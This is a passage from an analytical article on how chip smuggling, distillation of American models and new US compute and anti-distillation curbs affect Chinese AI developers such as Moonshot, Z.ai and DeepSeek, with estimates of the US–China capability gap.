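Chips have also reached China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Even if $3 billion had all been spent on H100s at $26,000 each, it would have bought only about 115,000. Huawei obtained more computing power than that from TSMC, which Heim reports made about 3 million dies for it through a Chinese front company, equal in computing power to about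 1 million H100s.

Chinese developers have therefore been short of chips, but much less so than one would expect from the export rules alone. This makes their progress weaker evidence of how far software can go without good hardware.

### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already run the training that produced its skills. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model trained on their models' answers picks up some of the resulting skills from ordinary text. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised the small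 model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it wants Congress to outlaw the practice.

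Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current gap at six to seven months and estimates 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely. The ChinaTalk estimate also includes other ways of following, such as copying methods that others have shown to work, buying the same training tasks and reading about promising ideas.

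Past trends on the capabilities index lead to a similar estimate. A 16-fold difference in compute is four doublings. At the 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues found, the US would lead by 18 points. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so that is a lead of about 15 months. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and spread their chips among developers in the same way. But it suggests that following the leader makes up for perhaps half of the lag that China's chip shortage would otherwise cause.

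Copying the leaders may not be enough to overtake them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If every developer had slow chips, there would be no leader to learn from, so the small gap between China and the leaders is weak evidence of how fast AI would advance in that case.

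### Moonshot's longer wait

Both kinds of help became harder to get in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at least for now. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. It also cites an unnamed person who knows Moonshot's operations, who says the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Chinese data centres could not make up the loss, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

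If Moonshot's whole six-month cycle depended on computing power, doubling its length would mean the company expected to lose half its chips. Some of the work, such as writing code, needs few chips, so the expected loss is probably larger than half. This is strong evidence that the number of chips matters to a developer's schedule. It is weaker evidence about chip generations, because Moonshot would face the same problem if the rented chips were old.

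The forecast describes the worst case and comes from one anonymous source. The Commerce Department will consider licences case by case. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe, but the new rule applies there too. Moonshot is also unusually exposed to the rule. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, which mix Nvidia and domestic hardware (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)).

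Z.ai's recent releases show which models a chip shortage delays. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. According to The Business Times, defences against distillation held it up, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, which did not need a new base model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction, telling VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between big releases, while losing remote chips mainly hurts the long pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

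Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if each new Chinese model arrived no further behind than before. A developer falls further behind every day until its next release, so its average gap is the gap at release plus about half the interval. Going from six months to 12 would add about three months to the average gap.

Huawei's chips may eventually make up the shortfall, but few developers have shown that they can train a leading model on them. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) is the only notable developer whose own training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. DeepSeek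 plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, about half the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. It intends to use them to serve customers and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026).
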